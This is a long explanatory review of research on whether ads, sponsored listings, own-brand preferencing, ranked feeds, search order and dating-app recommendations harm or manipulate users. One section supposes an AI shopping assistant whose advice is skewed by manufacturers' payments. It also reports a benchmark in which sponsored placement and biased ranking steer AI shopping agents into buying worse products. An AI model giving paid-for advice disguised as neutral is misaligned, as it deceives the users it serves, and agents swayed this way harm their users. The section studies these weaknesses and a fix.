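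Four of the researchers worked for Meta, and a fifth, Nils Wernerfelt, worked there during the research. Wernerfelt told Kellogg Insight that "all the regulatory brouhaha" about targeted ads may be misplaced, but he also warned against applying the result to other settings.

The experiment is good evidence that ads don't make Facebook much less attractive to most of its users, but much weaker evidence that ads don't harm them. If an ad led a woman to pay $40 too much for a coat, she would value Facebook less only if she noticed and blamed Facebook for it. The median would also barely change if ads seriously harmed a few people, for example by drawing one user in a thousand into ruinous gambling.

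Brynjolfsson and colleagues compared people who see ads with the few who don't while everyone else still does. This comparison doesn't measure what would happen if Facebook showed no ads to anyone. Facebook would then need another source of income, and the products on sale and their prices might change as well. The researchers think some of these wider effects of advertising probably benefit consumers.

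### Paid places in a shop

A sponsored listing in an online shop competes directly with the product the shopper is looking for, whereas an ad in a newsfeed interrupts someone reading about her friends. On Amazon, sellers bid for places in the results for particular search terms and pay when somebody clicks. Each winner pays the next-highest bid, so if three sellers bid $1.50, $1.20 and 90 cents for two places, the first pays $1.20 a click and the second pays 90 cents. Amazon also considers how relevant each product is to the search.

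For *Sponsored is the New Organic* (2024), Dash, Ghosh and colleagues ran 4,800 searches on Amazon's sites in the United States, India, Germany and France. In 85% of them, at least one sponsored listing came before the first "organic" (unpaid) result. Almost half of the sponsored products didn't appear in the first three pages of organic results. In more than half of the comparisons, the top sponsored products cost 50% more than the top organic ones.

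These figures show that payment changes the order a great deal, but not that it makes shoppers worse off. Amazon's organic ranking relies on past clicks and purchases, so a good new product starts far down the list, and buying an ad may be the only way to move it up. A more expensive product may also be better or come in a larger pack.

Yu (2024), in *The Welfare Effects of Sponsored Product Advertising*, collected the results of over a million searches in 2022 and found a smaller price gap, with top sponsored products costing 16% more than organic products in similar places on the same page. Yu then used a model of shoppers, sellers and Amazon to predict the effects of replacing all sponsored listings with organic ones.

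| Change from removing sponsored listings | If Amazon keeps its commission the same | If Amazon sets the commission that suits it best |
|---|---|---|
| Value to consumers | +12.6% | −4.3% |
| Sellers' profits | +14.1% | −8.4% |

If Amazon removed ads and kept the same commission, shoppers would gain because they would see better products and sellers would no longer have to raise prices to cover the cost of ads. But Yu predicts that Amazon would raise its commission by 4.7 percentage points. Ads discourage such an increase because a higher commission reduces what sellers can bid for them. Suppose a seller makes $6 on each sale after commission, and one click in ten leads to a sale. She can afford to bid up to 60 cents a click. If Amazon takes another dollar in commission, she can afford only 50 cents, so Amazon loses some of its ad income. Without ads, Amazon would have no such income to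 lose.

The losses in the last column are averages, and in nearly 40% of the markets Yu studied, shoppers would gain if ads were removed, even after the commission rose. Ads helped most where products were new and varied, because the organic ranking was less accurate there. In the model, shoppers and sellers would both do best if Amazon kept some sponsored places, but fewer than it has now.

Yu compares sponsored listings with the slotting fees supermarkets charge manufacturers. In both cases, a manufacturer who knows that a product is good can pay to get it noticed, but so can one with a poor product and a large budget. Yu's predictions depend heavily on the model, which leaves out Amazon's relevance scores and assumes that shoppers can judge how much a product is worth to them. If shoppers treat a high position as a sign of quality, as many did in Fong and colleagues' experiments, a paid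 position could mislead them in a way the main version of the model doesn't capture.

### Hiding the shop's own brands

Amazon also sells products under its own brand names, such as Amazon Basics, so it has a reason to rank them above other sellers' products. Farronato, Fradkin and MacKay, in *Self-Preferencing at Amazon* (2023), found that Amazon ranked its own brands higher than products that seemed similar. The advantage was 30% to 60% as large as the one sponsored products got.

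Amazon's own brands can take up advertising space too. *Auditing the Grid-Based Placement of Private Label Products* (Jaiswal, Vunnam and colleagues, 2024) found that these brands filled about 15% of the ad slots on the first page of results on Amazon's Indian site. Amazon had claimed in an antitrust investigation that the share was 2–3%. In a small test with 68 people on an imitation shopping site, own-brand products got three times as many clicks in the positions Amazon gave them as in random positions.

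Whether this harms shoppers depends on what they would have bought otherwise. To test this, Farronato, Fradkin and MacKay (2025), in *Vertical Integration and Consumer Choice*, recruited frequent Amazon customers in the United States, who installed a browser extension. For one random group, the extension hid Amazon's brands. For another, it hid random products, to show how much of any effect came from having fewer things to choose from. A control group saw the usual site. Participants chose products in set categories, with a chance of winning money and a product they had picked, and then shopped as usual for eight weeks.

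People who couldn't see Amazon's brands bought products with similar prices, ratings and delivery times, though with far fewer reviews. They didn't search any longer or visit other shops more often. So, by these measures, people who bought Amazon's brands weren't being tricked into buying something obviously worse or more expensive.

Farronato and colleagues then used a model to estimate that removing Amazon's brands from the categories where it sells them would reduce consumers' benefit by 5.5%, mostly because some people like those brands. About a tenth of the loss would come from other sellers raising their prices. In the model, moving the brands down to where similar products rank would also harm consumers slightly, because people who prefer them would have more trouble finding them.

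The experiment gives strong evidence about what people bought during the eight weeks it covered. The welfare estimates depend on the model, and neither they nor the experiment can show whether favouring its own brands will help Amazon drive out competitors over several years. Own brands were also not new. They make up nearly 20% of the products sold in physical shops, but only 2.5% of what the participants had bought on Amazon.

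A similar extension could hide sponsored listings, or label them more clearly, for a random half of shoppers. If those shoppers bought cheaper products than the other half and liked them as much, that would be much better evidence against paid placement than an audit of prices.

### When software does the shopping

A shopper who sees "Sponsored" on a listing can scroll past it. Suppose she instead asks an AI assistant which kettle to buy, and it names one and gives two reasons. If a manufacturer has paid the company behind the assistant, the payment could affect which kettle the assistant names, how it describes the kettle and which faults it leaves out. She is shown only one kettle, and she can't skip the advertisement because it is part of the advice. A note that "some answers are sponsored" wouldn't help her work out which reasons the assistant would have given without the payment.

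An assistant that takes payments from manufacturers is in a similar position to an estate agent on commission. A manufacturer could measure the influence of its payments by paying only on randomly chosen days and asking the assistant the same questions every day. Any consistent difference between the answers on paid and unpaid days would be the effect of the money.

An honest assistant can also be a poor shopper. Some assistants can now search a website, compare products and place an order, but the shop has its own interests. *CAVEAT* (Li, Epperson and colleagues, 2026) tests how such agents cope in nine imitation online marketplaces. In each task, the agent had to buy a product that met the user's requirements, and exactly one product was best. Each shop had a neutral version and a version that favoured other products through eight common selling methods, including sponsored places, biased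 ranking, and prices that left out some of the cost until later. The products and their true prices were the same in both versions, and the agent could find every fact before paying.

Agents based on five families of AI models bought the best product 78.6% of the time in the neutral shops and 17.3% of the time in the others. To separate the methods, Li and colleagues tested each one alone in a general shop, using GPT-5.6 Sol, the strongest model in the main comparison, with its reasoning limited. It bought the best product every time in the neutral version, 75.0% of the time with biased ranking alone, and 63.3% of the time with sponsored places alone. With all eight methods together, the figure was 51.7%, so most of the drop came from deciding what the agent saw first.

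The agents responded to position differently from the travellers on Expedia. Once those travellers had opened a hotel's page, its place in a random list no longer mattered. Li and colleagues moved a product that wasn't the best to a sponsored place near the top. When the product was in its normal place, the agent opened its page in 45 of 60 attempts and never bought it. When it was in the sponsored place, the agent opened its page every time and bought it 48 times. The agent may have stopped looking once it found something acceptable, before it reached the better product.

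More reasoning helped in small shops. At a higher reasoning setting, GPT-5.6 Sol bought the best product 90.0% of the time despite all eight methods. But in a shop with 2,112 products on 88 pages of results, its success rate at the same setting fell from 90.0% in the neutral version to zero in 50 attempts. It never looked beyond the first page. Ranking can therefore influence a shopping agent even though software doesn't get tired of scrolling.

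These figures don't measure how often agents go wrong in real shops. Li and colleagues made sure the shop never favoured the best product, though real shops sometimes do, and they usually switched on all eight methods at once. They also didn't test human shoppers, so the results don't show whether people would do better shopping for themselves.

This weakness can be at least partly fixed. Li and colleagues wrote software that made the agent write down the user's requirements before starting and gave it a tool to check, before paying, whether it had searched enough. In the large shop, the software raised the rate of best purchases from zero to 80.0%, while simply telling the agent to search widely and check its facts raised it to only 13.3%. In the smaller shop, the software raised a cheaper model's rate from 11.7% to 66.7%, but made it take 2.6 times as long.

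## Do ranked feeds and search results change opinions?

A shop can tell from its sales whether a new ranking has changed what people buy. Sales don't record opinions, so researchers who want to know whether a feed changes political views have to alter it for some people, then survey both them and people whose feed stayed the same. Outside academics and researchers at Meta ran several large experiments of this kind on Facebook and Instagram around the 2020 US presidential election.

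### Three months in time order

From 24 September to 23 December 2020, Andrew Guess and colleagues gave a random group of volunteers a feed that put the newest posts first, while a control group kept the usual ranked feed. This greatly changed what people saw on Facebook, as Iyer (2023) explains in *A Primer on the Meta 2020 US Election Research Studies*. The share of content from untrustworthy sources rose by more than two-thirds, and uncivil content fell by almost half. Posts from sources that shared the user's politics fell from 53.7% of the feed to 48.1%. People also spent 21% less time on Facebook, according to Eckles (2023) in *New research on social media during the 2020 election, and my predictions*.

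The surveys showed no significant differences in affective polarization, in how far apart people were on issues, or in whether they voted. Two related experiments on Facebook gave similar results. One removed all reshared posts, which cut the share of content from untrustworthy news sources from 6.2% to 2.5%. The other, reported in *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing* (Nyhan et al., 2023), involved 23,377 users and reduced what they saw from politically like-minded sources by about a third. This had no measurable effect on eight attitudes, including affective polarization and belief in false claims.

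These experiments are good evidence against large effects over three months, but they could easily have missed small ones. Before seeing the results, Eckles, who worked for Facebook until 2017, predicted effects on survey answers of at most 0.02 standard deviations. The estimates had standard errors of at least 0.01, and researchers usually rule out chance only when an estimate is at least about two standard errors from zero. An experiment with a standard error of 0.01 would therefore miss a true effect of 0.02 about half the time, and a less precise one would miss it more often.

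The ranked feed used for comparison was also unusual. Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues (2024) point out in *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?* that during the experiment, Meta made 63 temporary changes to Facebook's ranking to limit misinformation about the election. Using other data from Meta, they found that untrustworthy outlets' share of news views fell by about 24% in this period.

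The ranked feed had about 59 untrustworthy items for every 100 in the time-ordered feed. If the emergency changes had cut the ranked feed's number by 24%, it would normally have had about 78. Ranking would still have reduced untrustworthy content, but by 22% instead of 41%. These figures are rough because the two teams defined "untrustworthy" differently. The criticism also mainly concerns what people saw, and doesn't show that the experiment missed an effect on their attitudes.

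Joshua Tucker, who helped lead the project, gave other reasons for caution in Marketplace's *Virality, algorithms and echo chambers*. He said the results might have been different if people had used the chronological feed for two years instead of three months, or if the study had run when they weren't also hearing about an election on television and radio.

### Switching the ranking on

In all these experiments, people used to Facebook's normal ranking had part or all of it taken away. *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026) also tested what happens when people start using a ranked feed. The researchers ran their experiment without X's help in the summer of 2023, when users could choose between the ranked For You feed and a Following feed that showed posts in time order from the accounts they followed.

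The polling company YouGov recruited active users in the United States. Gauthier and colleagues randomly assigned each person to the ranked feed or the time-ordered feed for about seven weeks, and paid $2.50 to those who used it and came back for a second survey. Of the 4,965 people who finished, 3,759 had been using the ranked feed beforehand, and the researchers switched about half of them to time order. The other 1,206 had been using time order, and the researchers switched about half of them to the ranked feed.

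| Answer or behaviour at the end (%) | Stayed in time order | Switched to ranked | Stayed on ranked | Switched to time order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Priority given to issues Republicans consider important | 37.8 | 42.5 | 43.3 | 44.3 |
| Considers the investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable | 19.6 | 25.2 | 23.4 | 22.4 |
| Has no positive view of Ukraine's President Zelensky | 33.4 | 40.9 | 41.0 | 40.2 |
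| Follows a conservative account | 8.0 | 11.7 | 9.8 | 10.0 |

Turning the ranking on moved a combined index of opinions about policy and current news by 0.12 standard deviations in a conservative direction (plausible range 0.04 to 0.21). If the index follows a bell curve, that would take a person from the 50th percentile to about the 55th. Turning the ranking off moved the index by only 0.02, also in a conservative direction, which could easily be chance. Neither switch had a detectable effect on which party people supported or on affective polarization.

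Switching the algorithmic feed off had little effect even though that part of the experiment had three times as many people as the other, so a small sample can't explain the result. Most participants also followed their instructions. About 85% said they had kept to their assigned feed always or most of the time, and 89% of those whose browsers the researchers could check were using it. People who had to change feeds were slightly more likely to drop out than those who didn't (22.7% against 20.9%), but Gauthier and colleagues found that this didn't account for the results.

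The shift seems to have come mainly from Republicans and independents, while Democrats' views hardly changed, though the sample was too small to be sure. The experiment took place more than six months after Elon Musk bought the company and about a year before he endorsed Trump. X has changed its ranking since, so the results may not apply to its current feed.

To see what the ranking promoted, Gauthier and colleagues asked participants to install a browser extension that recorded the first 100 posts in each feed. Conservative posts made up 14.6% of the time-ordered feed and 17.1% of the ranked one, while liberal posts made up 32.0% and 33.0%. The types of account differed much more. News organisations' share of posts fell from 26.7% in the time-ordered feed to 11.3% in the ranked one, while political activists' share rose from 21.5% to 27.3%. People who switched to the ranked feed may therefore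 have changed their views partly because they saw less news, but the experiment can't separate this effect from that of seeing more conservative posts.

### Why switching off shows so little

The ranked feed also changed whom people followed. For example, a woman who switches from a chronological feed to a ranked one for seven weeks might see posts from accounts she doesn't follow and start following ten activists she likes. When she switches back, she still follows the activists and sees their posts. An experimenter who compared her feed before and after the switch back would find their posts in both, and might wrongly conclude that the ranking had never affected her.

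The Facebook experiments have the same problem. Their participants had used a ranked feed before the study began, so both groups started with whatever friends, pages and opinions it had already led them to. The experiments measured the effect of removing ranking for three months, and provide little evidence about how it had affected participants earlier.

Gauthier and colleagues have some direct evidence for this explanation. Turning the ranking on made people more likely to follow conservative activists, but had no significant effect on whether they followed liberal accounts or news outlets. At the end of the experiment, these people's *time-ordered* feeds had 60% more posts by conservative accounts than the feeds of people who had stayed in time order throughout. This comparison is less certain than the survey results because only 599 people across the whole experiment ran the extension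 at the end.

The answers in the table are also consistent with this. People who stayed on the ranked feed, switched to it, or switched from it to time order all gave similar answers. Only those who stayed in time order answered differently. But people had chosen their original feeds themselves, so other differences between them could produce the same pattern.

The main weakness of this explanation is that users who had chosen time order also differed in other ways. They were older, better educated and more interested in serious news. Gauthier and colleagues found that the results held when they reweighted the groups to match on such traits, but they acknowledge that they couldn't rule out differences in personality. People who change the default setting may also react more strongly to a new feed. Following new accounts may be only part of the explanation too, since an opinion can outlast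 whatever caused it. A stronger test would switch the ranking on for a random group of people and then, months later, switch it off for a random half of them.

Experiments in which people leave a platform also fit the explanation, because leaving cuts them off from the accounts they follow. Gauthier and colleagues note that people who gave up Facebook in 2018 became less polarized. In a 2020 experiment, giving it up appeared to reduce support for Trump, but the effect missed the threshold the researchers set in advance.

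### Removing the hostile posts

Putting a feed in time order changes many things at once, and some of the effects may cancel out. On Facebook, it increased untrustworthy content but reduced uncivil content. Researchers who write their own ranking software can change how one kind of post is ranked and leave the rest alone.

Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2024), in *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes*, did this on X during the 2024 election campaign. *Science* published the experiment in 2025. They had an AI model check political posts for eight features, including hostility towards the other party, support for political violence and opposition to working across party lines. They counted a post as polarizing if it had at least four. Such posts made up about a tenth of what participants saw.

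In one experiment, 1,256 people used X through a browser extension for ten days. The extension left their feeds unchanged for the first three days. For the next seven, it pushed polarizing posts far down some people's feeds and added more of them to other people's, while control groups kept their normal feeds. People who saw fewer polarizing posts ended up 2.1 degrees warmer towards the other party on a 100-degree scale, and people who saw more ended up 2.5 degrees cooler.

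Both effects were barely distinguishable from chance, with plausible ranges of about 0.2 to 4.1 degrees and 0.2 to 4.8. They were also about equal, which is odd because the first group saw 91% fewer polarizing posts than its control group, while the second saw only 23% more. If feelings changed in proportion to the number of posts, the second effect should have been much smaller. The added posts may have been especially powerful, or one of the estimates may be off. Still, the two experiments support each other because they moved feelings in opposite directions, as expected if the posts were the cause.

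Polarizing posts also made people angrier and sadder while they were using X, by about 4 or 5 points out of 100, but these effects had disappeared by the final survey. Reducing such posts did not detectably change how often people liked or reshared posts, or how long they spent on the site.

A week is a short time. The best evidence on whether such effects last comes from the six-month experiment by Stray and colleagues, whose alternative rankings reduced affective polarization by about 0.03 standard deviations on average. The five rankings worked as follows:

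- One moved up posts that showed qualities such as compassion, curiosity and reasoning.
- One did the same, and also moved down insults and expressions of outrage.
- One replaced political posts with posts that broke stereotypes, such as liberals taking a typically conservative position.
- One replaced them with political posts that an AI model expected both Republicans and Democrats to value.
- One added news from 95 credible outlets with a range of political views.

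Polarization fell under all five rankings, but only two of the reductions were individually statistically significant. Adding news reduced it by 0.044 standard deviations, and moving outrage down while moving constructive posts up reduced it by 0.042. Only moving constructive posts up had no significant effect, although the difference between this ranking and the one that also moved outrage down could be due to chance.

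Most of the other results were disappointing. The alternative rankings had no detectable effect on support for political violence, empathy for the other side, well-being or knowledge of the news. Even the ranking that added news didn't make people better informed. People reported slightly worse experiences on the platforms, especially when the software added news or stereotype-breaking posts. The gap in how people felt about the parties shrank partly because they felt cooler towards their own side. However, people became slightly more trusting of others in general.

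Stray and colleagues also tested ten main outcomes, which makes it more likely that at least one positive result arose by chance. The fall in polarization is more convincing because Piccardi and colleagues had already found an effect of similar size in the same direction.

Stray and Piccardi tested what a ranking designed to reduce hostility could do, while Gauthier and colleagues, who found no change in affective polarization, compared X's own ranking with time order. Their results therefore do not necessarily conflict. The experiment on X was also too small to reliably detect an effect of 0.03 standard deviations, so X's ranking could still have a small effect on polarization.

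### What people respond to and what they ask for

A feed that ranks for engagement treats a click or a reply as a sign that someone wants more of the same, but people may say otherwise when asked. *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2025) compared engagement-based ranking with users' stated preferences on X in February 2023. For each of 806 users, the researchers collected the first ten posts in the ranked feed and the ten most recent posts from accounts the user followed. They then mixed the posts together and asked the user about each one.

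Milli and colleagues found that the ranked posts were angrier than the recent ones by 0.47 standard deviations, and by 0.75 among political posts. The ranked posts were also more partisan and more hostile to the other political side, and reading them made users feel worse about that side by 0.17 standard deviations. The study measured users' feelings immediately after they read each post, so the change may not last. The experiments on lasting attitudes found smaller effects or none.

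Overall, users wanted to see the ranked posts slightly more than the recent ones, by 0.06 standard deviations, but they wanted to see the ranked political posts less than the recent political ones, by 0.18 standard deviations.

A later study of X, *Social media algorithms on X promote content that conflicts with your values* (Petrova, 2026), suggests one way this could happen. It found that the feed favoured posts that conflicted with users' own values, and the researchers suggest this may be because people tend to reply to posts they dislike. X's published formula raises a post's score when the user is likely to reply, even if the reply would be angry.

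One remedy is to rank posts by what people say they want. Milli and colleagues tried this by keeping the ten posts each user rated highest out of the roughly twenty they had for that user. The posts in the resulting feed expressed more happiness, less anger and less partisanship. Partisanship fell almost entirely because the feed contained fewer posts from the other side. Attacks on the user's own side became rarer, while attacks on the other side were about as common as before. Users might have welcomed polite posts from the other side, but there may have been few among the twenty.

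YouGov's *Frequent social media users are more likely to prefer the algorithm* reports that 46% of Americans prefer feeds in time order and 26% prefer ranked ones. Among the heaviest users, 44% prefer ranked feeds and 38% prefer time order. The survey can't show whether these users like ranked feeds because they have experienced them most, or use social media heavily because ranked feeds suit them.

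### When the most active readers set the order

Most experiments on feeds change what one person sees without changing what others see, so they miss effects that build up as users respond to a ranking and their responses change it. In *Rewarding Engagement and Personalization in Popularity-Based Rankings Amplifies Extremism and Polarization*, D'Ignazi, Fraxanet and colleagues (2026) built a small news site to observe these effects.

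They first showed 432 Americans randomly ordered lists of ten articles. The articles on each list covered the same event but came from outlets with different politics. Moving an article up one place made it about 1.09 times as likely to get a click. Over nine steps, that makes an article at the top about 2.2 times as likely to get a click as it would be at the bottom. People preferred articles from their own side. About half of those with strong views said they would like or share what they had read, compared with 30–40% of moderates and centrists.

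In the main experiment, 1,534 people used lists that changed as others clicked. In one version, everybody saw the same list and each click earned an article one point. In the other, the left, the centre and the right had separate lists, and a click followed by a like or share earned 101 points instead of one. Since people with strong views liked and shared the most, they had the most control over their side's list. On the right's list, articles from the far right had an average position of 3.2, compared with 7.7 on the common list. Moderate readers then saw those articles nearer the top, where articles get more clicks. Clicks on extreme articles from a reader's own side rose by about 20%, mostly replacing clicks on centrist news.

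The study by D'Ignazi and colleagues is good evidence that a feedback loop can move readers towards more extreme news without anyone intending it. They measured only clicks, so the study doesn't show that readers' opinions changed. They also changed personalization and the reward for likes at the same time, so the estimates of their separate effects come from simulations. A reward of 100 extra points is also an extreme case.

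On a real platform, people who write posts respond to the ranking as well. Clementson (2026), in *Feed algorithms shape the misinformation supply, not only what users believe*, argues that these writers learn from the ranking which messages spread, and this gradually changes what is available to everyone. If politicians become angrier because anger gets attention, people with time-ordered feeds will read angrier posts too. An experiment that compares ranked and time-ordered feeds will miss this effect because both groups experience it.

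### Search results before an election

People who search for information about a candidate usually have a question, and they may assume that the best answer comes first. The order of search results could therefore influence them more than the order of a feed. In *The search engine manipulation effect*, Robert Epstein and Ronald Robertson (2015) tested the effect of search order in experiments with undecided voters in the United States and India. They gave people a search page about an election and secretly ranked pages favouring one candidate first.

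Robert Epstein and Ronald Robertson concluded in a 2015 study that biased search rankings could shift undecided voters' preferences by 20% or more. The figure is relative, so a candidate who went from 50 supporters to 60 would have gained 20%. They also found that they could disguise the bias so that people showed no awareness of it.

This is strong evidence that the order of search results can affect a choice when people know little and have no other source of information. But applying the figure to a real election is risky. In most of the experiments, Americans were judging candidates for prime minister of Australia, about whom they knew almost nothing. They gave their preferences straight after searching, with no time to forget what they had read or to hear the other side. Real voters see advertisements, talk to their families and usually know which party they prefer. The experiment in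 India used real voters during a real campaign, but it too measured what people said they would do after one search.

The order of names on a ballot is a useful comparison because researchers can measure its effect on real votes. In Ho and Imai's study of California, being listed first detectably helped major-party candidates only in primaries, where party labels couldn't guide voters. If search rankings work similarly, a biased ranking would matter most in primaries, local elections and referendums on unfamiliar questions, and even a small effect could decide a close race.

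Showing that a biased ranking would change opinions doesn't show that a search engine is biased. Gauthier and colleagues cite several studies of Google and YouTube, including one led by Robertson, that found little evidence of "filter bubbles", in which software shows people mostly what they already agree with. Those studies don't rule out a bias that affects everyone's results in the same way. Researchers would need to randomise real search results during a campaign to measure how such a bias affects votes, but few search companies would allow this and many voters would object.

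### Which of these effects are manipulation?

A feed can change someone's opinion without manipulating her, for example by showing her an activist's post that makes a good argument. Gauthier and colleagues' experiment shows that X's ranking influenced people, but they didn't test whether the posts it promoted were misleading, so the experiment doesn't show that the ranking tricked anyone. In Science Media Centre Spain's *Study shows X's (Twitter) algorithm moves users towards more conservative political positions* (2026), Belén Laspra, a philosopher at the University of Oviedo, similarly saw evidence of incremental influence on particular attitudes, but not of "massive manipulation".

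If X had tilted its ranking to change people's politics and hidden this from them, that would be manipulation on the hidden-influence account. The tilt alone doesn't prove that X intended this. Gauthier and colleagues mention an earlier study that found Twitter's ranking favoured right-wing content well before Musk bought the company. The computer scientist Walter Quattrociocchi told Science Media Centre Spain that the shift in opinions could be a by-product of ranking for attention.

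On Klenk's account, a manipulator can be careless about the method but must want people to do or think something, so a change in opinion that is only a by-product is hard to call manipulation. A company that wants replies, and promotes whatever gets them, may be manipulating people into replying, but it isn't manipulating them into conservative opinions if it has no interest in what they think.

The findings of Milli and colleagues are closer to evidence of manipulation, because they suggest that the ranking exploited a weakness. People responded to political posts that they said they didn't want, and the posts made them angry. But someone can be glad afterwards to have read an upsetting post about a war, and people don't always choose more wisely in a survey than when they click. The case for calling this manipulation would be stronger if users had clearly asked for fewer such posts and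 the platform had kept showing them because they brought replies.

In the clearest case of manipulation, Epstein and Robertson themselves deliberately biased the order of search results and hid this from participants, who expected the order to reflect relevance. A search company that did the same to voters would be manipulating them under the trickery, hidden-influence and carelessness accounts.

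The rankings that reduced hostility could themselves be manipulative if platforms adopted them without telling users. In the experiment by Piccardi and colleagues, 74.2% of participants noticed no effect on their experience of X, even though they had agreed to take part and had installed the software themselves. If a platform quietly did the same to all its users to change how they felt about the other party, the influence would be hidden, however good the result. Susser and colleagues held that the martini drinker's friends had manipulated her even though she was better off. A platform could answer this objection by telling users what it was doing or by letting them choose the calmer ranking. The effect might disappear once users knew about it, but this would be easy to test by explaining the ranking to a random half of the people who get it.

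## Do dating and job platforms steer people or reflect what they would choose anyway?

Any number of people can read the same news article, but a woman on a dating app can go out with only a few of the men who like her, and a job opening usually goes to one applicant. When a few users of a dating or job platform get most of the attention, the software may have steered others toward them, or it may have correctly predicted whom people already wanted.

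### Both people have to agree

Researchers call a ranking two-sided if it predicts both people's choices, as a dating app's has to. Sekiya, Otani and colleagues (2026), in *Integrating Predictive Models into Two-Sided Recommendations*, explain how the Japanese dating app CoupLink does this. Men send most of the first likes there, so the researchers treat the app as ranking women for men. For each pair, it multiplies four predictions:

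score = chance that he uses the recommendations × chance that he likes her × chance that she logs in × chance that she likes him back

Sekiya and colleagues ran a simulation using CoupLink's predictions. Ranking women only by how likely each man was to like them brought each woman an average of 5.4 likes a day, but each man got 0.04 matches (mutual likes). Ranking by the full score produced three times as many matches, although the average number of likes per woman fell to 3.7.

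The full score is still flawed because the same women score highly with nearly every man. Suppose an app has two men and two women and can show each man one woman. The table gives the chance that each pair would match.

| | Clara | Dana |
|---|---|---|
| Adam | 60% | 40% |
| Ben | 50% | 40% |

Clara scores higher with both men, so the app shows her to both. This produces an average of 0.6 + 0.5 = 1.1 matches, and Dana gets none of them. Clara gets at least one match 80% of the time, so if she has time to get to know only one man, the app produces an average of 0.8 possible couples. If the app showed Dana to Ben instead, the average number of matches would fall to 0.6 + 0.4 = 1.0, but the average number of possible couples would rise to 1.0, because the men would no longer be competing for the same woman.

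Sekiya and colleagues measure this with "effective dates". They assume that a woman with several matches in a day pursues one of them at random. If she can expect μ matches that day, each counts as (1 − e^−μ) ÷ μ of a match. A match therefore counts as 0.93 if the woman expects 0.15 matches and 0.52 if she expects 1.5.

Their alternative ranking goes through all the pairs from the highest score to the lowest. It adds each woman to the man's list unless the list is full or she has already reached a limit of 1.5 expected matches a day. In the simulation, this produced 21% fewer matches than CoupLink's existing ranking but 7% more effective dates.

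### OkCupid's false percentages

The American dating site OkCupid shows users a "match percentage" for each person they might contact. Rudder (2014), one of the site's founders, describes in *We Experiment On Human Beings!* how the company tested whether this number predicted successful conversations only because people believed it. OkCupid took pairs whose calculated match was 30%, 60% or 90% and showed them one of those three figures at random.

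People sent more first messages when OkCupid told them that they were a good match. Rudder counted an exchange of four messages as a real conversation, and Live Science's *Like Facebook, OKCupid Experimented with Users* gives the chance of one for four of the groups:

| Calculated match | Told 30% | Told 90% |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 10% | 17% |
| 90% | 16% | 20% |

Because OkCupid chose the displayed figure at random, we can separate its effect from that of real compatibility. Across the rows of the table, a higher displayed figure added 7 percentage points for badly matched pairs and 4 for well-matched ones. Down the columns, a higher calculated match added 6 points for pairs told 30% and 3 for pairs told 90%. The displayed figure therefore mattered about as much as whatever the calculation captured. Rudder concluded that the "myth of compatibility" worked as well as the truth, though the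 site did best when it told well-matched pairs the truth.

Rudder doesn't say in his post how many pairs were in each group, and *OkCupid Experimented on Users, Then Blogged About It* (Prisco, 2014) describes them only as a "small sample". With 1,000 pairs in each group, a 3-point difference could be due to chance, but a 7-point difference almost certainly couldn't.

Four messages are also weak evidence that two people like each other. A user who commented on Rudder's post said she had spent two hours talking to dates who bored her, because the site had rated them above 90% and she hoped things would improve. If other people did the same, the false percentage made them more patient without making them fonder of each other. She suggested asking couples a few weeks later what they thought of each other.

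A reader of The Society Pages (2014) pointed out that many users probably never read the profiles closely and so had no reason to doubt the number. It would therefore be wrong to conclude that they believed it over the evidence in front of them.

OkCupid told the users their correct percentages only after the experiment. Its user agreement said that it could use personal data for research and analysis, according to Live Science, but agreeing to let a company study your data is different from agreeing to let it lie to you. Another commenter, who had run psychology experiments, thought that hiding photos or profile text was ordinary testing but that the false percentages were lies, and he recommended an independent review board. Dalton (2014), in *Why OKCupid sending users on bad dates was a good idea*, defended the company partly by arguing that most websites experiment on their users, though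 this doesn't show that the users agreed to it.

This was manipulation on both the trickery and hidden-influence accounts, since OkCupid deliberately gave people a false belief and relied on their not knowing. Marriage brokers also exaggerated how well suited people were, but their clients at least knew that the broker wanted a wedding. OkCupid could have asked for volunteers who accepted that some of their match percentages would be false for a month, as patients in a drug trial accept that they may get a placebo. They might have trusted the numbers less, so the measured effect would probably have been smaller.

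### What people already want

*Matching and Sorting in Online Dating* (Hitsch, Hortaçsu and Ariely, 2010) estimated what people wanted in a partner from the choices they made on a dating site. It then calculated which couples would form if everyone could find and compare partners without effort. The predicted couples resembled the actual matches on the site, and the partners were alike in many of the same ways as married couples. This suggests that people's own preferences explain much of why similar people end up together. But in some respects spouses are more alike than the model predicted, which leaves room for other causes, such as whom people happen to meet.

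People also agree to some extent about who is desirable. Bruch and Newman (2018), in *Aspirational pursuit of mates in online dating markets*, studied messages on a dating service in four American cities. They rated users' desirability by how many messages they received, giving more weight to messages from desirable people. The ratings formed a steep hierarchy. People tended to write to users more desirable than themselves, and the larger the gap, the less likely they were to get a reply. Software that learns only from first messages would therefore send even more people towards users who are unlikely to answer.

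Neither study shows what people would choose without a platform, because the site affects which people users come across and can write to. Its design also affects what they notice. On 15 January 2013, OkCupid removed all photos for seven hours. Activity on the site fell, but people replied to first messages 44% more often than on a normal day. When OkCupid restored the photos, 2,200 people were in the middle of conversations that had started without photos, and most of those conversations soon ended.

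The people who stayed on the site that day may have cared less about looks than those who left. But Rudder found a similar pattern among women who had used the company's blind-date app. They enjoyed their dates more or less regardless of how good-looking the man was, yet they judged men by their looks on the website. The website may have let these women act on a preference they already had, but it also gave them little besides looks to judge men by.

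It is also unclear which preferences a platform ought to reflect. Xia, Tu and colleagues (2014), in *Who is Dating Whom*, found that what users of the large Chinese dating site Baihe said they wanted differed significantly from what they did. Dating software often learns from what people do. For example, the system in *Reciprocal Recommendation System for Online Dating* (Xia, Liu and colleagues, 2015) treats two users as having similar tastes if they write to the same people, and as similarly attractive if the same people write to them. If a man says he wants someone his own age but mostly writes to younger women, such a system will show him younger women. Whether this serves him or steers him depends on whether we take his stated preference or his behavior as the baseline.

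### What the software adds

Celdir, Cho and Hwang (2024), in *Popularity Bias in Online Dating Platforms*, found that the more popular a user was, the more likely a dating platform was to recommend them. This could create a feedback loop, since people who are recommended more get more chances to attract likes. But the platform may also recommend popular users more because more people want to meet them, so this finding alone doesn't show that the software distorts anyone's choices.

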